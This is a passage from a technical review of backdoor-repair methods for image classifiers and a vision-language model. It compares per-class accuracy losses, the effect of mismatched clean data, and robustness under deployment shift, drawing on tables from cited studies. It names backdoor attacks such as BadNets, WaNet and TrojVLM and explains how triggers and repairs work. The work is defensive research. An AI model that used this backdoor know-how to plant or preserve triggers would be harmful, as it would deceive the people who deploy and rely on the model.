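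A separate CIFAR-10 test applied two other repair methods, FST and RNP, to models backdoored by two clean-label attacks, LC and SIG. Each method used 2% of the training data. FST fine-tunes the model while moving its final layer away from its backdoored weights. RNP makes the model unlearn and then recover, and prunes the neurons that this exposes. Against LC, RNP lost 2.05 points of accuracy on average and 13.80 in the worst class. Its tail loss, the average over the two worst classes, was 11.35, so the second-worst class lost about 8.9 points. The other eight classes gained slightly on average. Against SIG, RNP's losses were fairly even, at 0.01 points on average and 1.47 in the worst class.

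### Where the compensating gains come from

One likely reason repair improves 80 classes is that some backdoored models haven't finished training. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that BackdoorBench trains its WaNet and Input-Aware models for 100 rounds but schedules the first drop in learning rate for round 100. The drop never takes effect, so the models end up less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning such a model partly completes its training, and the gain looks like a benefit of repair.

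They tested this explanation by repairing twins, models trained with the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a backdoor. Averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, repair raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 1.84 points. When the researchers changed only the learning-rate schedule so that the rate fell as intended, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. The opposite change to the BadNets recipe turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

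Song and colleagues lowered the learning rate for their WaNet models. They used a separate procedure for Input-Aware and mention no such reduction, and that CIFAR-100 model started at 63.6% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for WaNet. Part of D3's gain on the Input-Aware model may therefore come from finishing its original training, which would explain how average accuracy rose despite the 25-point loss. Repairing a twin without the backdoor and recording its losses class by class would show how much of the unevenness is due to the backdoor.

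### The traffic-sign results

These are the full GTSRB results. The sample-weighted change is the ordinary one, in which common signs count more. The class-uniform change weights all 43 signs equally. All figures except ASR are in percentage points.

| Attack | Repair | ASR after | Sample-weighted change | Class-uniform change | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.92% | +0.47 | +0.76 | 1.64 | 7.52 |
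| BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 0.00% | +0.94 | +1.52 | 2.18 | 10.74 |
| BadNets | NAD | 2.07% | +0.28 | +0.42 | 3.08 | 10.19 |
| BadNets | ANP | 3.37% | −0.33 | +0.24 | 2.94 | 7.12 |
| BadNets | I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 | −1.79 | 10.95 | 29.44 |
| BadNets | D3 | 0.01% | +0.44 | +0.86 | 4.54 | 17.22 |
| WaNet | Fine-tuning | 2.96% | +0.87 | +1.35 | 1.77 | 6.00 |
| WaNet | Fine-Pruning | 5.26% | +1.34 | +1.87 | 0.94 | 5.33 |
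| WaNet | NAD | 1.01% | +0.78 | +1.15 | 1.55 | 5.56 |
| WaNet | ANP | 1.02% | +0.39 | +1.27 | 2.72 | 10.00 |
| WaNet | I-BAU | 0.01% | +0.74 | +1.31 | 4.25 | 16.39 |
| WaNet | D3 | 0.00% | +0.97 | +1.37 | 2.39 | 11.33 |
| Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 0.39% | +1.75 | +1.89 | 3.28 | 14.44 |
| Input-Aware | ANP | 0.06% | +0.20 | −0.27 | 4.56 | 14.44 |
| Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | +0.14 | 6.60 | 25.19 |
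| Input-Aware | D3 | 0.00% | +1.42 | +1.50 | 3.16 | 11.11 |

Average accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 cases, but every repair lowered accuracy on at least one sign class by five points or more. NAD and I-BAU raised the average by almost the same amount against WaNet (0.78 and 0.74 points), but I-BAU's largest loss on a single class was three times NAD's.

The usual remedy for uneven class sizes is to average over classes instead of images. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses a class-uniform score for GTSRB for that reason. Such a score can reveal a model that is poor at rare signs. In *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), for example, a classifier did very well on common signs but had a significantly lower class-balanced score. Class averaging doesn't help much here, since the two averages in the table differ by 0.46 points on average and never by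 more than 0.88, and the class-uniform one also rose in 14 cases. Uniform weights make a loss on a rare sign count for more, but gains on other signs can still offset it.

GTSRB's small classes also limit what a single worst-class figure can show. The published losses for the target class are all multiples of one image in 180, which is consistent with 60 test images scored in three repetitions. At 30 photographs per physical sign, those 60 images would show only two signs. A model that began to misclassify every photograph of one sign would lose 50 points in the class, though it might still classify another sign of the same type correctly in better light.

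### Which classes lose

The target class is likely to lose the most accuracy, because the channels that push triggered images towards it may also help the model recognize its clean images, as the yellow neuron did in the invented network. The results for ANP fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, the class that lost 52 points was the target, and no other class lost more than about 24. With WaNet, the target lost 16.67 points and was again the worst-hit class in every repetition.

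In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, however, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. On GTSRB with WaNet, the target class lost no accuracy under any of the six methods, while some other sign lost between 5 and 16 points. An owner who guessed the target correctly and checked only that class would have missed these losses.

Different repair methods tend to damage different classes. Song and colleagues identified the worst-hit fifth of the classes under each method. For each pair of methods, they then divided the number of classes in both sets by the number in at least one. The median was 0.22, with a range from 0.04 to 0.75. Two random sets would score roughly 0.11 to 0.14, so the typical overlap is greater than chance but too small to predict which classes the next method will damage.

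The unevenness persisted when the researchers changed the target class or the architecture on CIFAR-100, but it varied widely in size. ANP's tail loss against WaNet was 2.6 points on one architecture and 15.4 on another.

### What an uneven loss means on the road

If a repair lowers accuracy on stop signs by 20 percentage points and changes nothing else, the model makes about 59 more mistakes on GTSRB's 12,630 test images, assuming equal classes. Overall accuracy then falls by less than the gap between the average human and the best entry in the 2011 competition. On the road, however, the model misreads an additional one in five stop signs. Because errors cluster by sign, it would probably misread some signs all the way to the junction, so taking several photographs of the same sign would not help much.

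Speed limit signs make up a third of the images, so a 20-point loss across all of them lowers average accuracy by nearly seven points. A loss confined to the 30 km/h sign could still lower the average too little to notice.

It also matters which wrong class the model predicts, and neither $D_{\max}$ nor the tail loss measures this. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is much more dangerous than reading it as 20, and mistaking a stop sign for "priority road" is worse than mistaking it for "no entry". Confusion matrices from before and after repair would show these errors. Song and colleagues report the size of the losses on GTSRB but don't name the signs.

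Checking each class takes more data than checking the average. A few hundred labelled photographs of signs are enough to detect a 16-point fall in overall accuracy, but 400 photographs spread over 43 classes give only about nine per class, so a 20-point loss in one class means about two more misclassified photographs. An owner with a limited budget could collect more photographs of the signs where a mistake is most dangerous and set a separate limit on the accuracy loss for each.

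### How defence papers choose their tests

Published evaluations rarely give an owner this kind of information. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. A typical paper used three datasets. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

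Many papers leave out even average accuracy. Papers reported clean accuracy for about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences, compared with 65% and 80% for ASR. Some of these defences only detect backdoors and don't change the model, so the omission is not always a fault. Most papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. In BackdoorBench's BadNets setting, seven of eight defences lowered a backdoor-free twin's accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and the eighth severely reduced the accuracy of most twins.

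Thresholds and other settings mostly came from trial and error, without a clear rule for choosing them on new data. CLP's $u$ is a typical example. Abad and colleagues therefore re-tested 15 defences with the default settings in their official code, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four network architectures and five attacks, and also ran the defences on models with no backdoor. On MNIST, NAD removed most of the backdoors from three common attacks and kept accuracy above 90%. On harder data, it did much worse. These are the average accuracies of models that never had a backdoor:

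| Dataset | No defence | After NAD | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 80% | 68.3% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 69% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

(The first column is a plain average over the four architectures. Some runs with a defence failed, so the columns may not cover exactly the same models.)

Random guessing would achieve 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU's attack success rate (ASR) on backdoored ImageNet-1K models stayed below 5% at every poisoning rate, so a paper that reported only ASR could have presented these ruined models as successful repairs.

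These collapses are evidence of a practical task gap, because settings that work on small images can destroy the accuracy of a model for a harder task. The methods might lose less accuracy with other settings. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make several defences look worse than they are, and results from Song and colleagues support that. In Song and colleagues' main experiments, with candidates chosen for accuracy, I-BAU lost 0.7 to 4.6 points on the CIFAR-100 models, compared with about 40 points in the re-tests, although the networks differed.

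A defender who chooses their own settings will likely get a result between those two. Xu, Xu and Zhu compared two ways of choosing ANP's pruning threshold on the BadNets twins. Accuracy fell by 2.49 points with the usual benchmark procedure, which chooses the threshold using ASR on test data, and by 6.44 points with a rule that doesn't use ASR.

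## Repair with clean data from a different source

In Song and colleagues' experiments, every repair used clean images from the model's own training set. Many owners don't have such images and must use images from other sources, which creates an auxiliary-data gap. In published tests, this gap has increased the loss of clean accuracy from half a point to more than 30 points, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the repair uses the images.

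*Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) adds that companies often keep their training data private even when they offer the model for download. Someone who downloads the model can photograph new signs, or download or generate images, but these may differ from the training images in camera, lighting, country or class.

### How mismatched images mislead a repair

Suppose the owner of the invented two-sign network has only photos of British signs. Britain has stop signs but doesn't use the yellow diamond for priority roads, so the clean set contains 100 photos of stop signs, 20 of them faded. On these photos, the red neuron has a mean activation of 0.9, and the idle, square, yellow and outline neurons have a mean of zero.

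Fine-Pruning therefore can't distinguish the neuron that detects the trigger from the two that recognise priority roads. It can remove all four inactive neurons, and the network will still score 100% on the British pictures. On the German test set, the pruned network classifies every sign as a stop sign, so its clean accuracy is 50%.

Fine-tuning does damage in a different way. Every British picture carries the label "stop", so training keeps lowering the network's constant, which makes "stop" more likely for any input. Once the constant drops from −0.5 to −2.5, the network misclassifies the 20 snowy priority-road signs. Accuracy is then 90% on German signs and still 100% on the British pictures.

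The same thing happens in a real network because training stops near a minimum of the loss on the original task. Let $L$ be that loss, $\theta$ the trained weights, $g$ the gradient computed on the auxiliary images and $\eta$ the step size. One step of fine-tuning changes the original loss to roughly

$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g,$$

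where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves. Near a minimum, $\nabla L(\theta)$ is close to zero, so the middle term almost vanishes. The last term can only raise the loss, and it grows with the square of $g$. Images like the training images produce a small $g$ and do little harm, whereas unfamiliar ones can produce a large $g$.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a traffic-sign model. For 90% of the clean images, the gradient size was 0.001 or less. Images synthesised by an earlier method often had larger gradients, and accuracy dropped quickly during repairs that used them. In a GTSRB test, changing the synthesis to favour images with small gradients raised accuracy after repair from 86.5% to 92.7%. This result supports the explanation better than a correlation would, because the researchers changed the gradients deliberately.

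Repair with mismatched images can also leave the backdoor in place. I-BAU, the repair method in these tests, finds small input changes that make the model misclassify images and trains the model to resist them. If the model already has low confidence on the images, many such changes exist, and I-BAU may find one unrelated to the trigger.

### German signs repaired with Chinese ones

Chen and colleagues also tested the foreign-sign example with real data. They trained GTSRB models with eight backdoors and repaired each with I-BAU, using either German signs from the training data or signs from TSRD, a Chinese database. The results given here are averages over the eight attacks, calculated from their rounded results.

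| Images used in the repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| German signs | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| Chinese signs | 63.2% | 32.0% |
| Synthetic signs from FRED | 93.0% | 7.1% |

Repair with German signs lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while repair with Chinese signs lowered it by 34 points. The loss with Chinese signs ranged from about 4 points to 72 points for WaNet, where accuracy fell from 98% to 26%. Repair with Chinese signs also removed the backdoor less reliably. The attack success rate was still 83% after repair for one attack with a nearly invisible trigger.

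The signs' country of origin is only part of the difference. The Chinese signs came without German labels, so Chen and colleagues had the backdoored model assign each picture to one of its 43 German classes, which left some classes with few images or none. I-BAU then trained the model on those labels. An owner who labelled the Chinese signs by hand, and discarded those with no German counterpart, might lose much less accuracy. The amount of data also differed, because the repair with German signs used 20 images per class and the repair with Chinese signs used the whole set.

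The damage doesn't seem to come from removing the backdoor. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a GTSRB model to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 93.8% to 91.4% after fine-tuning on German images, and to 32.3% after fine-tuning on Chinese ones.

FRED, Chen and colleagues' own method (last row of the table), uses the Chinese signs more indirectly. It trains an image generator on them, then searches for outputs that the backdoored model confidently assigns to each German class. The search favours images with small gradients and stable predictions. This method recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the model still lost 4 points.

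Chen and colleagues generated 100 images per class with guidance from a backdoored model, and a trigger detector found no triggers in them. Such guidance might reproduce the trigger in the images, and repair with those images would then train the backdoor back in.

### Five kinds of clean data compared

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared data sources more systematically. They trained backdoored models on 95% of the training data and repaired them with five kinds of image:

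- Seen images come from the training set itself, with the poisoned ones removed. The researchers used their own record of which images they had poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't have.
- Reserved images are the 5% of the original data that the model never saw.
- Brightness-shifted images have altered lighting that the training did not include.
- Synthetic images come from generative models.
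- External images, used only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The selection follows the recipe of an earlier dataset that fills CIFAR-10's ten classes with ImageNet pictures, so the objects are of the right kind but the photographs come from elsewhere.

The full study covers seven attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Low Frequency, Input-Aware, SSBA and SIG) and seven repair methods. Each repair method used the same amount of data, 5% of the training set. This control matters because Xu, Xu and Zhu found that varying only the amount of clean data changed the measured loss of clean accuracy from Fine-Pruning by about four points.

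The results below are clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor. ANP prunes neurons, NPD adds a small trainable layer that filters the features, and the other four methods fine-tune the network. Of these, FT is plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM trains toward weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the loss, and SAU trains on adversarial examples.

| Method | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
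|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| NPD | 87.9% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| FT | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| FST | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% |
| Average | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 80.1% |

Repair with external images left accuracy an average of 8.1 points lower than repair with reserved ones. The backdoor was gone for all four sources, with ASR at 3.3% or below, so differences in backdoor removal don't explain the gap. The external images also have suitable labels, so guessed labels can't explain the loss here, though they might for the Chinese signs.

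Wei and colleagues conclude that brightness-shifted, synthetic and external images all degrade accuracy significantly. For BadNets, the table supports this only for external images. Brightness-shifted images lowered accuracy by about half a point on average and synthetic images by about one point, and SAU did better with both than with reserved images.

Plain fine-tuning lost the most from the change to external images (12.3 points), followed by FT-SAM (10.5) and FST (9.0). SAU lost 6.9 points, ANP 6.3 and NPD only 3.5. Wei and colleagues explain that methods that change fewer weights are less vulnerable to bad data. The gap between SAU and ANP is small, though, so the division between fine-tuning and the other methods is not sharp.

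Moving the weights further can harm accuracy but also help remove a backdoor. Seen images preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor working, for example when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack. Unseen images were more effective in that case, probably because they moved the weights further from their backdoored values. An owner who compares data sources by clean accuracy alone could therefore choose the one that is least effective at removing the backdoor.

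Repair with synthetic images lowered accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 but much more on harder tasks. With FT-SAM, the average accuracy over three attacks was 90.6% on GTSRB and 18.7% on Tiny ImageNet. Backdoored GTSRB models in the other studies averaged about 94% to 98% before repair, so the synthetic images probably lowered accuracy by several points. On Tiny ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues' backdoored models averaged 63%, which suggests that repair with synthetic images removed most of the model's ability to tell its 200 classes apart.

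### Adjusting the images to suit the model

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), changes the auxiliary images before the repair begins:

1. Take an auxiliary image $x$ with its label $y$, and start with a change $\epsilon$ of zero.
2. Run $x + \epsilon$ through the backdoored model and compute the classification loss $\ell$ for the label $y$.
3. Adjust $\epsilon$ to lower the loss, but keep the change to every pixel value within 0.1.
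4. After 100 such steps, pass the adjusted image to the repair method.

In symbols, GIC solves

$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le 0.1} \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon),\, y\big)$$

for each image, where $f$ is the backdoored model. An adversarial example changes an image slightly to make the model wrong, and GIC changes it slightly to make the model right. A low loss usually comes with a small gradient, so the adjusted images should push the weights less during fine-tuning.

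GIC raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of method and data source for BadNets. With external images, average accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.5%, and plain fine-tuning gained the most, 8.6 points. With reserved images, average accuracy rose to 88.7%, still 3.2 points higher than with external images.

The gain held for other attacks. When Wei and colleagues used FT-SAM and external images to repair CIFAR-10 models against six attacks, GIC raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 88.5%. With the synthetic signs on GTSRB, it raised accuracy from 90.6% to 94.9%, which would be about 540 more test images classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 42.6%, still far below that of a healthy model.

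Although the guide is itself backdoored, average ASR rose only from 3.0% to 3.3% in the six-attack test. The risk was that the changes to an image would add something like the trigger, since that might be the quickest way to make the model assign the image to the attacker's target class. A limit of 0.1 per pixel would not rule out a faint trigger, but even for Blended, which uses a faint pattern, ASR rose only from 10.1% to 10.5%.

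The theory behind GIC is weaker than the experiments. For a model with two classes, Wei and colleagues prove that an adjusted image and a training image with the same confidence $p$ have features whose squared distance is at most

$$4M^2 - \frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer. If $M$ is 10 and $\|W\|$ is 1, no two feature vectors can be more than 20 apart anyway, and a confidence of 99% only lowers that limit to 17.8. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the images look alike to the model.

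GIC also needs a correct label for every image and, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, some similarity between the two datasets. Small changes to the pixels can't add a priority-road sign that is missing from the clean set.

### Using the model's own answers as labels

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a repair method that needs no labels. The method copies the backdoored model, randomly resets some of the copy's weights, and trains the copy on clean images to reproduce the probability the original assigns to each class. Images of things outside the model's classes are still usable, because the original assigns probabilities to them too.

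They repaired CIFAR-10 models with four sets of images. The averages below cover six attacks.

| Images used in the repair | Number | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.6% | 3.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2,500 | 91.1% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 92.0% | 9.7% |
| GTSRB | 2,500 | 82.6% | 18.0% |

Repair with Tiny ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by only half a point more than repair with matching images did, while repair with traffic signs lowered it by 9 points more. Pang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the "large domain gap" between GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, and CIFAR-10. The gap here is between the auxiliary data used for repair and the model's training data. Signs are a narrow set of flat, simple shapes, so they probably activate few of the features a model needs to recognise dogs and aeroplanes.

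The main weakness was in removing the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 61.8% for the Blended attack with Tiny ImageNet and at 83.9% for the WaNet attack with traffic signs. When Pang and colleagues spread a fixed total of 2,000 images over more classes, accuracy barely changed but ASR tended to fall.

Plain fine-tuning lost 12 points of accuracy with ImageNet photographs in Wei and colleagues' tests, while this method lost half a point with the same number of photographs from Tiny ImageNet. The networks and training settings differed, but the training target probably explains some of the gap. Training on the original model's probabilities keeps the repaired model close to its old behaviour, whereas training on new labels moves it away from that behaviour. When Pang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the original model's top prediction, as Chen and colleagues did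 for the Chinese signs, accuracy with Tiny ImageNet fell by a further 2.3 points.

A similar domain gap can harm defences that don't modify the classifier. *BDFirewall* (2025) cleans incoming images with separate models, and training those models on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 5.3%.

### A possible counterexample in vision-language models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, use clean data even more sparingly. Their method, OrthoPurify, repairs models that describe pictures in words. In the main setting, the attacker has poisoned only the adapter, a small module that converts image features into input for a language model. The weights from before the attack are public.

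1. Subtract the public weights from the backdoored ones to get the update $\Delta W$ that the attacker's training produced.
2. Train the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which gives a rough picture of an honest update.
3. Compare the ten strongest directions of the two updates, and mark any direction in the backdoored update that lies more than 50° from the honest ones.
4. Remove the marked directions, collected in a matrix $D$, from the backdoored weights: $W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W D D^\top$.

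The clean data decides only what to delete. The repaired model never trains on it.

Yang and colleagues repaired the captioning model LLaVA-1.5-7B after two attacks and varied the clean data. The matching data were COCO photographs with captions. The three mismatched datasets were photographs from another collection (Flickr30k), the same COCO photographs with captions cut from about ten words to four, and data for a different task, answering questions about pictures (VQAv2). They measured clean performance by CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones written by people and can exceed 100.

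| Clean data | CIDEr, BadNets | CIDEr, TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| COCO | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Flickr30k | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| COCO, short captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
| VQAv2 | 119.3 | 108.6 |

ASR dropped to zero in all eight cases, so the method removed the backdoor even with mismatched data. After the TrojVLM attack, repair with even the worst-matched data left the model performing slightly better than before. Yang and colleagues call the performance loss from mismatched data acceptable.

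Every kind of mismatched data gave lower scores than matched data, by 6.6 to 14.1 points for BadNets and 7.7 to 21.5 for TrojVLM. Repair still raised the scores after TrojVLM, because the attack had damaged the captions and the repair undid some of that damage. The TrojVLM result therefore contradicts the claim that mismatched data always leaves a model worse off or still backdoored, but it fits the claim that mismatched data gives lower scores than matched data. The loss doesn't follow any simple scale of mismatch, since data from a different task did the least harm after BadNets and the most after TrojVLM.

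*GARD* (2026), a repair for CLIP-type models, tests a much smaller gap than a change of country, with only one class in a thousand missing from the clean data. Removing all 20 images of the attacker's target class from a clean set of 20,000 lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 60.0%, and ASR stayed below 1%.

These results only partly apply to small sign classifiers. OrthoPurify needs weights from before the attack, and a classifier that the seller trained from scratch has none. If the seller started from a public ImageNet model, the owner could subtract those weights, but the final layer for the 43 sign classes would still have no earlier version to compare with. Yang and colleagues repaired an ImageNet classifier built on CLIP, where ASR fell from 95.3% to zero and accuracy went from 70.7% to 70.9%, but they tested mismatched data only on captioning. Using clean data to choose what to delete,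 without training on it, is easier to transfer. It is still risky, because Fine-Pruning deleted the wrong neurons when it used the British signs.

### What data-free repair avoids and gives up

CLP and C&C use no clean images collected by the owner, so an auxiliary-data gap can't harm them directly, although C&C's synthetic images may be poor substitutes for real signs. But without clean images, the owner can't notice or correct a loss of accuracy, which can be very large. Chen and colleagues also ran CLP on their eight GTSRB models. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 94% for six, but fell to 18% for one and to 1% for the WaNet model, whose ASR was still 99%. They attribute the failures to triggers that change the input too much for CLP's assumption to hold. That could explain why a backdoor survived, but a badly chosen threshold seems a likelier reason for the drop in accuracy, especially since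 CLP kept 89.8% accuracy on a WaNet sign model in tests by Xu and colleagues.

Fine-tuning after CLP might recover some accuracy, but it needs images, so the auxiliary-data gap applies again. Checking the result is easier. An owner could do it without labels by running the original and repaired models on the same few hundred photographs of local signs and counting how often they disagree. The original is accurate on clean signs, so a repaired model with 1% accuracy would disagree with it on almost every photograph.

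## Repaired models under deployment shift

The claim about deployment shift is that a repair that lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary test images lowers it more on inputs unlike the training data. An owner who tests a repaired sign classifier on a few hundred local photographs, all taken on clear days, learns how it performs in clear weather but not in fog.

### Measuring the extra cost

A domain here is a set of conditions, such as daylight or fog. Let $A_d$ be the clean accuracy in domain $d$, and $C_d$ the drop that a repair causes in it. The extra cost under shift is then

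$$E = C_{\text{shift}} - C_{\text{train}},$$

where "train" stands for new test images taken in the same conditions as the training data. Suppose a repair lowers accuracy from 98% to 96% on ordinary signs and from 84% to 80% in fog. The costs are 2 and 4 points, so the extra cost is 2 points. The 14 points that the original model lost in fog don't count, because the repair didn't cause them.

The same quantity can be written as

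$$E = \left(A_{\text{train}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{shift}}^{\text{after}}\right) - \left(A_{\text{train}}^{\text{before}} - A_{\text{shift}}^{\text{before}}\right),$$

so a positive extra cost means that the repair widened the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

### How small margins could raise the cost

A repair can reduce clean accuracy more under deployment shift even if it does exactly the same thing to every image. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and is not evidence about real networks.

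A prediction is correct when its margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, is above zero. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 in training conditions and 1 in fog, and that the repair lowers every margin by 0.3. Accuracy is $\Phi(\text{mean})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

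| Conditions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $\Phi(2.0)$ = 97.7% | $\Phi(1.7)$ = 95.5% | 2.2 points |
| Fog | $\Phi(1.0)$ = 84.1% | $\Phi(0.7)$ = 75.8% | 8.3 points |

The repair lowers accuracy by 6.1 points more in fog. It causes an error only when the margin before repair was between 0 and 0.3, and fog pushes many more images into that range.

The same arithmetic gives a rough prediction for fog from the accuracy loss measured on ordinary signs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CLP lowered average accuracy on German signs from 98.0% to 93.5%, which corresponds to a margin drop of 0.54. In fog where the original model scored 84.1%, the same margin drop would lower accuracy by about 16 points. This prediction depends entirely on the assumptions behind the arithmetic, but it suggests that the effect could be large enough to matter.

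The extra accuracy loss disappears if the repair lowers margins in fog by just under 0.09 instead of 0.3. It also disappears if the shift is so severe that the model has few correct answers left to lose. At a mean margin of −1.7, the original model is right only 4.5% of the time, and the repair lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, the same as in training conditions. Under a more severe shift, the loss is smaller.

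The effect reverses if the repair removes a feature that causes errors under shift. Suppose the invented two-sign network is used at night, when yellow street lamps make stop signs activate the yellow neuron at 0.5. The original network then misclassifies the 20 faded stop signs as priority-road signs and scores 90%. Removing the square and yellow neurons corrects those 20 errors but adds 20 on the snowy priority-road signs, so accuracy stays at 90%. The repair lowers accuracy by 10 points by day but not at night, so the shift reduces the loss by 10 points. A neuron that detects the trigger could cause similar errors if something in the new conditions resembles the trigger.

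### What ordinary pruning does under shift

Most of the relevant evidence comes from networks without backdoors, which researchers pruned to save memory. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and removed the smallest weights during training until 10% of the weights remained. They tested these networks and unpruned ones on ordinary photographs and on copies with simulated fog, blur, noise and other corruptions. They also tested both on ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because they are very hard for networks to classify. The accuracy losses below are calculated from their results.

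| Test images | Unpruned accuracy | Accuracy with 90% pruned | Cost (points) | Extra cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.68% | 72.60% | 4.08 | |
| Changed brightness | 69.49% | 64.12% | 5.37 | 1.29 |
| Fog | 56.21% | 50.36% | 5.85 | 1.77 |
| Changed contrast | 42.30% | 38.04% | 4.26 | 0.18 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.89% | 36.87% | 4.02 | −0.06 |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 30.80% | 13.02 | 8.94 |
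| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 16.94 | 12.86 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.89% | 0.36% | 0.53 | −3.55 |

With 90% of the weights removed, pruning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.25 points more on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones, across all twelve corruptions that Hooker and colleagues list. Three kinds of noise account for most of this extra loss, which averages about 1 point for the other nine corruptions. With 70% of the weights removed, pruning lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on ordinary photographs and by an average of 0.8 points more on corrupted ones.

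The margin model explains part of this pattern. The accuracy loss on ordinary photographs corresponds to a margin drop of 0.13, which should lower accuracy by 4.6 to 5.1 points on each corrupted set. Accuracy did fall by about 5 points on average across the nine corruptions without noise. It fell by 12.6 to 16.9 points under the three kinds of noise, far more than the model predicts, so pruning probably damaged something the network uses specifically to classify noisy pictures. The model predicts little extra loss from corruption here because many ImageNet margins are already small on ordinary photographs. The loss could grow more in fog for a sign classifier that starts at 98% accuracy.

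Relative and absolute losses in accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Hooker and colleagues divide each loss by the accuracy before pruning. By that measure, the loss on ImageNet-A is 60%, the largest of all, which seems to strongly support the claim. In percentage points, it is smaller than the loss on ordinary photographs, because the unpruned network was already wrong on more than 99% of ImageNet-A.

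Their study also gives some evidence about which images pruning affects. They selected the photographs for which the most common answer among pruned networks differed from that among unpruned ones. Unpruned networks were 39.8% accurate on a sample of these photographs, compared with 76.8% on the whole test set, which fits the idea that pruning mostly changes predictions with small margins. In a separate test, 85 people judged that 43.6% of such photographs required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the others. Telling speed-limit signs apart requires the same kind of distinction.

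*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured the extra cost directly and called it "difference in excess error". It compared how much a network's error rises from ordinary to shifted images before and after pruning, which is the second formula for $E$ written in terms of errors. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted images, the extra cost reached more than 2 points after pruning individual weights and more than 3 after pruning whole filters. The filter result is more relevant to repair, since CLP and Fine-Pruning also remove whole channels. The extra cost appeared even though the researchers retrained the networks after each round of pruning, on the original data and for as many epochs as the first training.

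They also measured how much of a network they could prune before its error rose by more than half a point.

| Network and what was pruned | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, filters | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG-16, filters | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Wide ResNet, individual weights | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, filters | 13.7% | 13.5% |

The safe amount of pruning fell by 19 points for VGG-16 and hardly changed for ResNet-18. For some kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, it dropped almost to zero. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur after deployment. This is sensible for someone who wants a smaller model, but the owner of a backdoored model who follows it has to deal with the backdoor another way.

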